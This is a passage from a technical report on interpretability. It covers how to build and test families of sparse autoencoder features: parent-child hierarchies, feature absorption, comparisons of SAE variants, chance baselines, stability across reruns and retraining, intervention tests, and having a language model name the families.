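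The second round starts without the exoplanet feature. The algorithm now accepts the edges with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Transits and atmospheres both point to hot Jupiters, and atmospheres also points to flares. The two roots, transits and atmospheres, give two families, {transits, hot Jupiters} and {atmospheres, hot Jupiters, flares}, and hot Jupiters belongs to both. Only hot Jupiters and flares remain for the third round, and the weight between them is below the threshold, so the algorithm finds no more families.

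The last step is to remove duplicates, which are families that overlap by more than 0.60. {Atmospheres, flares} and {atmospheres, hot Jupiters, flares} share two of three members, an overlap of 0.67, so only one stays. Suppose we keep the larger. It shares three of five members with the full family, an overlap of exactly 0.60, so both stay. The final list has families of five, three and two features.

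The example also shows two weaknesses. In the first round, the tree kept a link of 0.30 and dropped one of 0.40, so its links are not always the strongest relations in the data. The tree also counts flares as a child of atmospheres, although 70% of the flare abstracts do not activate the atmosphere feature. The strict definition of a child used by Chanin and colleagues would exclude flares.

### How good the families were

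GPT-4o wrote each family's description from the labels of its members and also made the predictions used to score that description. A family is "clean" if its description reached 0.8 on both F1 and correlation. The scores are medians over families.

| Dictionary | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Parent-child ratio | Share of features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 0.36 |
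| Astronomy, 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 0.31 |
| Astronomy, 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 0.24 |
| Machine learning, 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 0.23 |
| Machine learning, 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 0.30 |
| Machine learning, 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.41 |

The F1 scores look respectable, but every median correlation is below 0.8, so at least half of the family descriptions would fail the test that each member's own label had to pass. O'Neill and colleagues looked at some of the low-scoring families and judged most of them spurious.

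The parent-child ratio is the average number of abstracts that a child shares with its parent, divided by the average number that two children share. A high value is supposed to show a hierarchy. In the five-feature example, the averages are 182.5 and 41.2, for a ratio of 4.4. However, the method always makes the more frequent feature the parent, and a frequent feature shares more abstracts with every other feature. If the five features were independent, the ratio would still be 4.3. The published ratios, from 1.2 to 11.8, come without this baseline, so it is hard to know how much hierarchy they reflect.

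In the largest machine-learning dictionary the ratio is 1.2, so children appear together almost as often as they appear with their parent. Its families are closer to topics than to hierarchies, yet it has the largest share of features in clean families. Among individual families, too, a high ratio is only weakly associated with a good description (rank correlation 0.22). A language model can evidently describe a group well whether or not the group has a real parent.

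The team also checked whether its families form shapes like the circle of weekdays. It applied the projection method of Engels and colleagues to example families and found no curves. The points fell along straight lines, one line for abstracts that activated only one member.

One family in the astronomy SAE covers machine learning, with features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression, so the team could compare it with the machine-learning SAE. Both SAEs use the same embedding space, which let the team match each member to the machine-learning feature with the closest decoder direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.59, and replacing the astronomy labels with those of the matches lowered the correlation by only 0.07. But some pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 were barely related, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations".

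### Editing a search query with a family

O'Neill and colleagues also tested families in a search engine that returns the ten papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's. For each of 50 queries per field, they set one active feature to zero, raised an inactive one and decoded the result into a new query. A language model then compared the old and new search results and chose from five options which feature had gone up or down. As a baseline, another model rewrote the query in words to make the same change. When the new query had a cosine of 0.75 with the original, editing single features was about 20% more accurate than rewriting.

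To edit a family, the team changed all its members, including the parent, by the same amount. These edits were about as accurate as edits to single features, but only down-weighting did better than rewriting. The team's explanation is that suppressing a general concept means suppressing all of its special cases, whereas strengthening it does not require strengthening them all at once.

The geometry of the decoder also suggests that families may be better suited to removing a subject from a search than to adding one. Raising a feature by $\delta$ adds $\delta\, d_i$ to the query, so raising seven perpendicular features moves the query $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times as far as raising one. Setting seven features to zero changes only those that were already active. The test used only families with good descriptions, which are a minority.

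### What a parent-child link should satisfy

A threshold of 0.1 keeps a link even if the parent is absent from 90% of the child's abstracts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, from June 2026, proposes a much stricter set of requirements, each with a measure that needs no human labels. All of its experiments use images. It requires each feature to be interpretable and lists six other properties.

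| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Share of links in which the child's images resemble one another more than the parent's images do |
| Sibling similarity | Average cosine between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | Probability that the parent is active, given that the child is |
| Activation dominance | Probability that the parent's activation is at least as strong as the child's, given that both are active |
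| Refinement | Probability that at least one child is active, given that the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, over images with an active child |

Random features would score 0.5 on abstractness. As a check, the team applied the measure to the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, and 94% of the links passed. The other targets are less strict. Refinement should be high but need not be 1, because a picture of a tennis court may activate "tennis" without any more specific feature. Dominance need only hold on average. A model can detect a racket with high confidence but have low confidence about whether it is for tennis or squash.

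Suppose a "tennis" feature has activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on four images, and its child "tennis racket" has 2, 4, 6 and 8. Refinement is 1, because the child is active on all three images that activate the parent. Implication is 3/4, because the parent is inactive on the last image. Dominance is 1/3, and the correlation is −1 because the parent's activation falls steadily as the child's rises.

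### Hard and soft absorption

This pattern has a simple cause. Let $d_c$ be the child's decoder direction and $\delta$ the amount of the parent's direction it contains. When the child has activation $z_c$, it already adds $\delta z_c$ of the parent's concept to the reconstruction. If the image contains an amount $T$ of that concept, the parent only has to supply the rest:

$$z_p = \max(0,\; T - \delta z_c)$$

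With $T = 4$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this gives the numbers in the tennis example. On the first three images the parent activates too weakly, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* calls soft absorption. On the fourth it does not activate at all, which is the familiar hard absorption. In this simple model, hard absorption occurs when soft absorption is strong enough to reduce the parent's activation to zero.

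Hard absorption removes links from a family. If the parent is inactive on most of the inputs that activate a child, their overlap falls, and the child ends up alone or under another parent. A low threshold such as 0.1 keeps some of these links but also admits weak ones, such as the link between atmospheres and flares. Soft absorption keeps the link but makes the parent's activation strengths misleading. Someone who ranks images by the activation of "tennis" to see what the family is about would find the clearest rackets at the bottom of the list.

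*When Trees Are Not Enough* uses the same decomposition to repair a dictionary during training. The repair moves the amount $\delta z_c$ from the child back to the parent and leaves the child with only the child-specific part of its direction. The reconstruction stays the same because the sum of the two contributions doesn't change.

### Six kinds of SAE compared on images

The June 2026 study applied its measures to six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 features and 64 active at a time. Two of them are Matryoshka SAEs. In one, the first 96 features must reconstruct the input as well as they can by themselves, and so must the first 288, the first 672 and so on up to the full dictionary. In the other, the number of active features grows from the 64 strongest to all of them.

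Nested dictionaries penalize absorption. Suppose again that the token "short" has one unit each of "starts with S" and "short" in perpendicular directions, and that only the "starts with S" feature is in the inner dictionary. If that feature stays active, the inner dictionary has a squared error of 1 and the full dictionary has none, for a total of 1. If the "short" feature absorbs it, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error rises to 2, which is also the total. An ordinary SAE counts only the error of the full dictionary, which is zero in both cases, so that error doesn't favor keeping the general feature active.

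Of the six, only H-SAE has an explicit hierarchy, a fixed tree in which each of 361 parents has 16 children. For the others, the team built a graph after training, using a method that Wittenmayer and colleagues had evaluated in a user study. The method links a parent to a child if the parent is active on at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by their strength. In the tennis example, the parent is active on three of the four images, but these account for only 12 of the child's 20 units of activation, so the weighted share is 60% rather than 75%. The team also discarded any parent whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary, to exclude features that are active nearly everywhere.

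The table shows the result for SAEs trained on CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Children per parent | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 |
| EWG-SAE (separate sparsity penalties for groups of features) | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 |
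| H-SAE (fixed tree) | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE (picks features one at a time) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The standard SAE did better than its lack of structure would suggest. About a third of its features joined the hierarchy, and they scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But when a parent feature was active, its children seldom were. Dominance and correlation were also low, so soft absorption was common even though the 90% rule had already screened out the hard form. EWG-SAE was no better, and often slightly worse.

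Both Matryoshka SAEs improved the activation measures, but with nested dictionaries most features were abstract, and children were about equally likely to be more general or more specific than their parents. Nested sparsity gave the best hierarchy overall and the only one with many features beyond the second level. One branch runs from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, although the bird family also includes angels. Another branch groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", which makes sense for a model trained on captions.

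Some of the depth in the nested-sparsity SAE's hierarchy is probably repetition. Its siblings have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.02 in the standard SAE. Features at the second level are clearly more specific than those at the first, but specificity barely changes below that, so a child at the fourth level may often be another version of its parent.

In H-SAE, the fixed tree makes parents and children activate together, so refinement was frequent. Their activation strengths were still poorly correlated, which is a sign of soft absorption. The abstractness score was close to zero, far below 0.5, which means the children were almost always less specific than their parents. Swapping parents and children would not help, because many of the children had no recognizable concept. For example, a coherent parent for environmental pollution had children whose top images had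 nothing in common.

MP-SAE reconstructed the input best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained against 11% for the standard SAE, but its features formed no hierarchy. It picks one feature, subtracts it, and fits the next one to the remainder, so related features rarely activate together. Linking its features by a different measure produced a graph of 504 features, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links.

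Every type had many parents whose activation fell as their children's rose. The ranking of the methods changed little with two other models, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 (on its image tokens), which suggests that the training method matters more than the model. It is not known whether the ranking also holds for text. The 90% rule also favors SAEs whose features activate together.

### Building the tree into a text dictionary

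*Tree SAE* tests hierarchical training on text, at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. It arranges 24,576 features in two or four layers and assigns each feature to a parent in an earlier layer or to an artificial root. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The loss adds up the errors of the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries.

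A fixed assignment would leave many children with parents that are rarely active. During training, the algorithm moves inactive children to the parents with the most accumulated error per child, counting the child to be added. If parent A has an error of 90 and two children, and parent B has an error of 40 and none, the next child goes to B, where its share of the error would be 40 instead of 30. These moves reduced the share of inactive features in one layer of a four-layer tree from 8% to almost zero. The paper still lists inactive features as a limitation because its trees have more of them than other SAEs do.

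The gate guarantees that a child is active only when its parent is, but this alone is little evidence that their meanings are related. In one of the paper's SAEs, a feature for time expressions such as "weekdays" and "today" was also weakly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so the feature for those political words counted as its child by co-activation. Another feature had no discernible meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, and it had perfect scores as the parent of many others.

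*Tree SAE* therefore adds a condition on decoder directions. The team trains a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child is active and takes the probe's direction, $d^*$, as the true direction of the child's concept. The pair's score is

$$S(p,c) = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

which is high only if both features contribute to that concept. The political feature fails this test, while the real time features pass. Direction alone isn't sufficient either. For a feature that represents "Monday", a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the probe than the time parent was, yet it is not a more general concept.

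Looking for a high decoder cosine between parent and child would miss most of these pairs. Among pairs in which the child is never active without the parent, the average absolute cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a standard SAE. Random vectors in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.029. Two perpendicular features can still both be close to $d^*$, each scoring up to 0.71 if $d^*$ lies halfway between them. Clustering by decoder direction is therefore a poor way to find parents, even if it works well for near-duplicates.

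### Training a hierarchy or adding one afterward

The Tree SAE paper compared dictionaries by sampling 100 parents from each, listing their children and counting a parent-child pair as hierarchical if the decoder directions of both features were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had a clearly higher share of such pairs than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and standard SAEs. Some advantage was expected, because the measure comes from the same paper and closely matches what its training method aims for. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs were about equal on absorption and splitting, and both did better than the standard SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the input more accurately than both Matryoshka and standard SAEs.

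*Tree SAE* identified child features in its own dictionaries in two ways, from the learned tree and from the features' on/off records after training. The learned tree found only slightly more good parent-child pairs, so most of the improvement over other dictionaries came from learning better features.

The Matryoshka SAE's nested sparsity gives a richer hierarchy but less accurate reconstruction, and the size of the loss depends on the model. For CLIP, it left 11.2% of the variance unexplained, against 11.0% for the standard SAE. For DINOv2, it left 23.2%, against 20.3%. Nested dictionaries also concentrate activity in the general features. In the Tree SAE paper's four-level Matryoshka SAE, trained on GPT-2, the innermost 1,536 features, 6% of the dictionary, supplied on average 21 of the 32 active features per token, leaving about 11 for the 23,000 specific ones. Within a Tree SAE, children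 of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of one another.

A tree also allows only one parent per feature, whereas a graph built after training can give a feature several. *When Trees Are Not Enough* tries to learn such graphs during training. It warns against adding parents one link at a time, because co-activation and redundancy produce false links, and instead scores a whole set of parents $P$ by how closely their combined contribution matches the child's:

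$$S_{\mathrm{rep}}(c,P) = 1 - \frac{E\big[\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p\|^2\big]}{E\big[\|z_c d_c\|^2\big]}$$

where the averages run over inputs that activate the child. If the child contributes (1, 1, 1, 0) and two parents contribute (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), either parent alone scores 1/3 and both together score 2/3. Adding an unrelated third parent that contributes (0, 0, 0, 1) lowers the score to 1/3 again, so the pair wins. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which rules out copies. In an artificial model with known relations, the method recovered every parent set exactly.

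However, this score conflicts with the findings of *Tree SAE*. The score treats a shared direction as a sign that two features are related, and a parent perpendicular to its child always scores below zero. But *Tree SAE* found nearly perpendicular pairs among children that never activate without their parent, and concluded that a parent and child can divide a concept between them with hardly any overlap.

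Retraining a published dictionary is rarely an option, and it is easier to build the graph after training. The evidence favors removing the features that are active nearly everywhere, then combining a strict co-activation rule, such as the 90% threshold, with a probe for each child. Neither check can recover a link that hard absorption has erased from the activations. To find those links, the analyst has to look for children whose decoder directions contain the direction of a parent that is inactive when they are active, or start from a dictionary trained to avoid absorption.

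## Testing whether a family is more than an artifact

Clustering methods can produce families even if the dictionary contains none. K-means and spectral clustering return as many groups as the analyst asks for, and HDBSCAN and Leiden can find patches of random data that happen to be denser than the rest. An analyst therefore needs to check whether a family is better than chance, whether it reappears when the analysis is repeated, whether its texts have something recognizable in common, and whether the model uses it. Running the tests in this order makes sense because the first needs only data the analyst already has, while the last requires running the model with altered activations.

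### Random groups and shuffled data

The simplest control replaces each member of a family with a random feature of similar frequency. Without this matching, a family of very common features would easily beat the random groups, because frequency alone raises scores such as the Jaccard similarity. The analyst can match frequencies by sorting the features into ten frequency bins and drawing each replacement from the same bin as the original.

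Suppose the seven members of a family have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.12, and the highest average among 1,000 matched random groups is 0.03. The family passes, since a random group would score this high at most about once in 1,000 draws. A family fails if its score is in the middle of the random ones. With a cutoff of 1%, about 8 of 800 meaningless families would pass by luck.

Comparing a family with random groups of features is too easy a test if it uses the same score that formed the family. The algorithm searched the whole dictionary for features with high similarity, so even an accidental family will score higher than a random group. A fairer control runs the entire method on shuffled data. For co-activation, the analyst can shift each feature's activation record along the corpus by a different random distance, wrapping around at the end. Each feature keeps its frequency and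 its bursts, but any remaining co-activation is accidental. For decoder directions, the analyst can use random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, which preserves any component that all directions share. If the method finds 800 families in the real data and 600 equally good ones in the shuffled data, most of the 800 may be artifacts.

A chance baseline can change the meaning of a published score. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* sorts features by the kind of token they respond to (symbols, letters, digits or a mixture) and measures purity, the share of features that match the most common kind in their cluster. Clusters of decoder directions scored 0.754, and the paper's own graph-based clusters scored 0.760. However, letters were not the most common kind in any decoder cluster, and the decoder clusters where symbols were most common also had a purity of 0.754. This suggests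 symbols were the most common kind in every decoder cluster. If so, 0.754 is just the share of symbol features in the sample, and random clusters would have scored about the same.

### Adjusted mutual information

Many tests compare two groupings of the same features, such as one by decoder direction and one by co-activation. The mutual information between two groupings can be high even if they are unrelated. Suppose we divide 16,384 features at random into 1,024 groups of 16, and then do so again. Identifying a feature's group in either division takes 10 bits. Once we know its group in the first division, there are at most 16 possible groups in the second, because the first group has only 16 members. Choosing among 16 takes 4 bits, so the two random divisions share about 6 of 10 bits, a normalized score of 0.60. With 128 groups of 128, the score would be about 0.12.

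Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Li and colleagues used to compare lobes with decoder geometry, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two groupings into 1,024 groups share 7 bits and 6 are expected by chance, their normalized score is 0.70, but their AMI is only (7 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.25. An AMI near 0 is a clear failure. No fixed value counts as a pass, so it helps to rerun each method and measure how well it agrees with itself. An AMI of 0.25 between two methods is strong if each method's AMI with its own rerun is only 0.35, but weak if it is 0.95.

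AMI can also measure how closely groups match human categories. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, clustered words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how many active SAE features they shared in Gemma 3 270M, then compared the clusters with categories from psychology studies. The best AMI was lower than the best from the model's ordinary word embeddings. The test grouped words rather than features, but the result is a reason not to assume that a set of readable features follows human categories.

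### Reruns and resampled text

A family that is more than an artifact should reappear when the analyst changes something that should not matter. The easiest check is to rerun the clustering with new random starting points. The next easiest is to resample the text, drawing whole documents rather than single tokens because tokens from one document are not independent. The analyst should also vary the number of groups or the similarity threshold. After each rerun, the analyst counts the pairs of features that stayed together.

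For example, suppose the first run puts six features into the groups {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the second run returns {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Four of the first run's six pairs (AB, DE, DF and EF) stay together, or 67%. {D, E, F} keeps all three of its pairs, while {A, B, C} keeps one of three. The second run also creates three new pairs by adding C to the other family. New pairs have to count against a rerun, because a rerun that put all six features in a single group would keep every old pair.

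The adjusted Rand index does this and corrects for chance. Six features form 15 possible pairs, of which the first run joins 6 and the second joins 7, so chance alone would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs in common. The index is

$$\frac{4 - 2.8}{\tfrac{1}{2}(6+7) - 2.8} = 0.32$$

where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. Putting all six features in one group would score 0.

A single index for the whole dictionary can hide good families among bad ones, so the analyst should also record how often each pair of features shares a group across reruns. If D, E and F share a group in 19 of 20 reruns, the family passes. If C joins A and B in only 8 of 20, a map should mark C as a doubtful member. Increasing the number of groups always separates some pairs, so the analyst should then check whether the smaller groups fit inside the old ones. A family of 20 that splits into two groups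 of ten is stable in this sense, but one that scatters across nine groups full of features from other families is not.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) shows why stability needs its own test. The team linked 258 features of a driving model by their phi coefficients over 106,360 scenes, using a main threshold of 0.35, and repeated the clustering at other thresholds. If the scenes were independent, the phi of two unrelated features would have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a link would hardly ever arise by chance. But the threshold can still determine which features form a family.

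A stable family can also be meaningless. Sorting features by frequency gives the same groups every time, and k-means can split data that has no real clusters at nearly the same places in every run. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* reports that its clusters were stable across random seeds and graph settings, but this doesn't answer the question about their purity.

### Training the dictionary again

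All these reruns keep the same SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in another, choosing the pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both times.

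In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs of 32,768 features shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs of about 131,000 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Features without a match can still be meaningful. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. A single dictionary evidently leaves out many interpretable features. If a family disappears after retraining, it may have been an artifact, or the new dictionary may lack its features.

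Smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 91.8% of features had a match in another run when the dictionary had 512 features, compared with 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match for a 15-feature SAE trained five times on sentences. These studies used different matching rules, but they suggest that broad categories are easier to recover than fine ones. Families are also broad, so they may survive retraining too.

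The training method also affects how many features recur across runs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), GPT-2 dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty shared 75.3% of their features across runs, compared with 46.5% for dictionaries that kept a fixed number of features active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found that dictionaries trained with the penalty were more stable, but at similar sparsity these explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for dictionaries with a fixed number of active features.

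### Do families survive better than single features?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappears in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features activated less often, mattered less to the model's predictions and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Longer training did not eliminate them, and they still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

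An artificial example shows how a group can reappear across training runs even when its individual features don't. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run produced a different set. A circle of weekdays could behave similarly, with the same plane in every dictionary but no individual feature that matches across dictionaries.

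In GPT-2, the subspace of the unstable features in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of its own run. But the effective dimension of this subspace is 59% to 65% of the model's dimension, and a fixed subspace with 59% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length. The result supports the explanation from the artificial example but doesn't show that families of five or ten features survive across runs.

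*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* provides more relevant evidence. The authors measured each feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. They expected isolated features to be more stable but found the opposite. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had closer neighbors about 82% of the time.

A feature in a crowded region might match a neighbor of its true counterpart, so the study also compared activations. Matched features from different runs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had at most 0.03. In another control, the study randomly rotated the other dictionary, which kept its geometry but removed any real correspondence. Closeness to neighbors then no longer predicted which features matched best. Families of similar decoder directions should therefore contain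 features that are more reproducible than average. The study did not test whether the same features would end up in a family together again.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that broader semantic clusters "may remain more consistent" than single features. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by clustering two dictionaries separately and comparing the families.

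Comparing the stability of families with that of single features would need a strict definition of survival. Suppose each feature has a 42% chance of reappearing, independently of the others. A random group of five would then have at least one surviving member 93% of the time, at least three 35% of the time, and all five only 1% of the time. A lenient rule would therefore make almost any family look more stable than a single feature. A better test would match families by the texts that activate them and apply the same rule to random groups of matched size and frequency.

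### Telling real groups from decoys

If a group has a common subject, a reader should be able to distinguish its texts from a random mixture. An informal post from 2026 describes such a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The author collected nearly 25 million activations from one layer, grouped them by k-means into 64 clusters, and repeatedly split those in two to get 2,048. In each trial, a language-model judge saw two sets of 20 snippets, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, while the decoy took one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would succeed half the time.

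The judge answered correctly in about 97% of trials for clusters and about 79% for the features of an SAE with 65,536 entries. With 500 trials per condition, the difference is far too large to be luck. The judge did nearly as well with only 64 clusters, so a group can be broad and still easy to recognize.

But the test clusters activations rather than features. It assigns each token's whole activation to exactly one cluster, whereas an SAE describes the same token with many features at once. The 97% therefore shows that simple clustering can produce recognizable groups of texts without an SAE, but it doesn't measure how good feature families are.

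The comparison with SAE features was also uneven. Each of the 64 broad clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. The average SAE feature had about 39, so the judge saw roughly the upper half, including many weak activations. The author mentions that this may explain the gap. Some clusters also consist largely of one word, such as "in", which makes them easy to recognize from the marked tokens alone.

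A fair version of the test for feature families would draw snippets equally from all members, at the same relative activation strength. Otherwise, one frequently active member could supply all 20 snippets, and the judge would recognize that feature rather than the family. Some decoys should come from similar families, since unrelated topics such as cooking and law are easy to tell apart. A family passes if the judge recognizes it clearly more often than matched random groups. If the judge recognizes each member but not the mixture, the features are interpretable individually but not as a family.

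Recognition is also weak evidence about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but features could still get high detection scores. An untrained model can still respond consistently to particular words, and a judge can recognize those words.

### Switching groups of SAE features off and on

Intervening on a group of features tests whether the model uses it. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* describes such a test on Gemma 2 2B. The team gave the model short prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". For each token, they kept the five strongest SAE features in every layer, and they linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After dropping very common features, they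 treated each connected set as a module.

It then chose the modules for each concept and relation by hand, mainly by switching modules off and checking how the output changed. Feature labels were a poor guide; for example, no module from the prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

To test the modules, the team reworded the questions, switched off the module for the concept or relation in each question, and amplified another module. For a question about the language of China, amplifying the Nigeria module should change the answer to English. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended.

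| Module changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The method almost never succeeded in switching to the synonym, antonym or past-tense relation. The team suggests that these relations have no single set of output words to promote and may depend more on other parts of the model.

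For country facts, the team also tried the single most influential feature in place of each module. The success rates fell from 96% to 83%, from 93% to 83%, and from 90% to 75%. Modules therefore worked better than single features, although one feature was often enough. Removing the country modules barely affected other tasks, leaving accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. The verb modules were much less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

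Unlike the families in the rest of this report, the modules combine features from many layers. Two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1 within a prompt that contains it once, so a country module may largely be the same concept repeated across layers. Its advantage over a single feature could come from changing several layers at once or from making a larger total change. A stricter control would change random features in the same layers by the same amount.

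### The same question asked of neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran a larger test with neurons instead of SAE features. For ten million prompts, they estimated how strongly each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B influenced the predicted next token and kept the top five in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together far more often than their frequencies would predict. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities at six levels of detail, and kept those with up to 128 neurons.

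They tested the communities on another ten million prompts and measured each change in the model's prediction by its KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. A community explains a prompt if it meets three conditions in the same set of layers.

| Neurons removed | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The community | At least 0.7 |
| All others in those layers | At most 0.2 |
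| All in those layers | At least 0.7 |

The last two conditions exempt a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts. The last one also excludes layers that barely affect the prediction, where keeping almost any group would appear to be enough.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers except these six and four of the frequently influential neurons gave only 0.053.

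Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of test prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The best single level of detail covered only 5.7%, so an analyst who chooses one number of groups may miss many useful groups.

The team's control is a good model for testing feature families. In a smaller run, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, preserving every community's size and layers and every neuron's frequency. The shuffled communities still covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones, so without this control the whole 9.94% would have looked like evidence for groups. One possible reason shuffled communities still pass is that a community can pass in a single layer, where one decisive neuron may be enough.

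These results don't carry over directly to SAE features. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so they don't depend on an SAE's random seed, and removing them introduces no reconstruction error. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so keeping one family and removing all other features changes the prediction partly because of information the SAE never captured. The analyst has to add the reconstruction error back in or measure its effect separately.

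But the same kind of test would work for feature families, including the 814 groups that Bhalla and colleagues found with the Leiden algorithm in their work on post-training. The test should remove whole groups, because members can replace one another. In the "an" community, removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

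Families whose members are alternatives, such as the days of the week, need a different intervention. If only the Wednesday feature is active on a token, switching off all seven weekday features has the same effect as switching off that one. A better test is to replace one member with another and check whether the model's answer changes to match, as Engels and colleagues did when they moved activations around the weekday circle.

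Topic families may be useful even if they fail every intervention test. When Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify their communities, 42% of the communities completed common phrases, while only 9% promoted the vocabulary of a topic. A family of immunology features could help a reader find the right part of a dictionary even if the model never uses those features as a unit. The family would still need to pass the tests of chance, stability and recognition, but it would need an intervention test only to support a claim about how the model works.

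## Having a language model name and summarize a family

A family that passes the tests in the previous section is only a list of feature numbers. To be useful on a map, it needs a name of a few words and a summary of a sentence or two. People can write both, but slowly. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) asked seven people to describe 40 clusters of 20 sentences each and to rate how similar their descriptions were. They took 140 minutes on average, or 3.5 minutes per cluster. At that rate, one person would need about 47 hours for the 814 groups that Bhalla and colleagues found in one dictionary.

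Language models are much cheaper. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that describing and grouping some 585 features with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about \$0.60. But a fluent name can be wrong, so every name needs a score.

### What to put in the prompt

Giving the language model only the members' labels takes the least compute, and is probably enough for a family such as the 17 compass-direction features in GPT-2 Small. However, any mistakes in the labels can carry over into the summary. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to find differences between collections of texts, and relabels the 200 features that differ most before a language model summarizes the differences. An analyst can likewise relabel any family member with a low detection score.

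Activating texts let the model correct a bad label. They should come evenly from all members, because otherwise the members that activate most often supply most of the texts. Suppose a family resembles the immunology neighborhood in Claude 3 Sonnet, with five features for vaccines, influenza, antibodies, immunosuppression and legal immunity. If the legal feature accounts for 50 of the family's 1,000 activating texts, a random sample of 20 contains one legal text on average and none at all 36% of the time. Taking four texts from each member ensures that the legal feature is represented.

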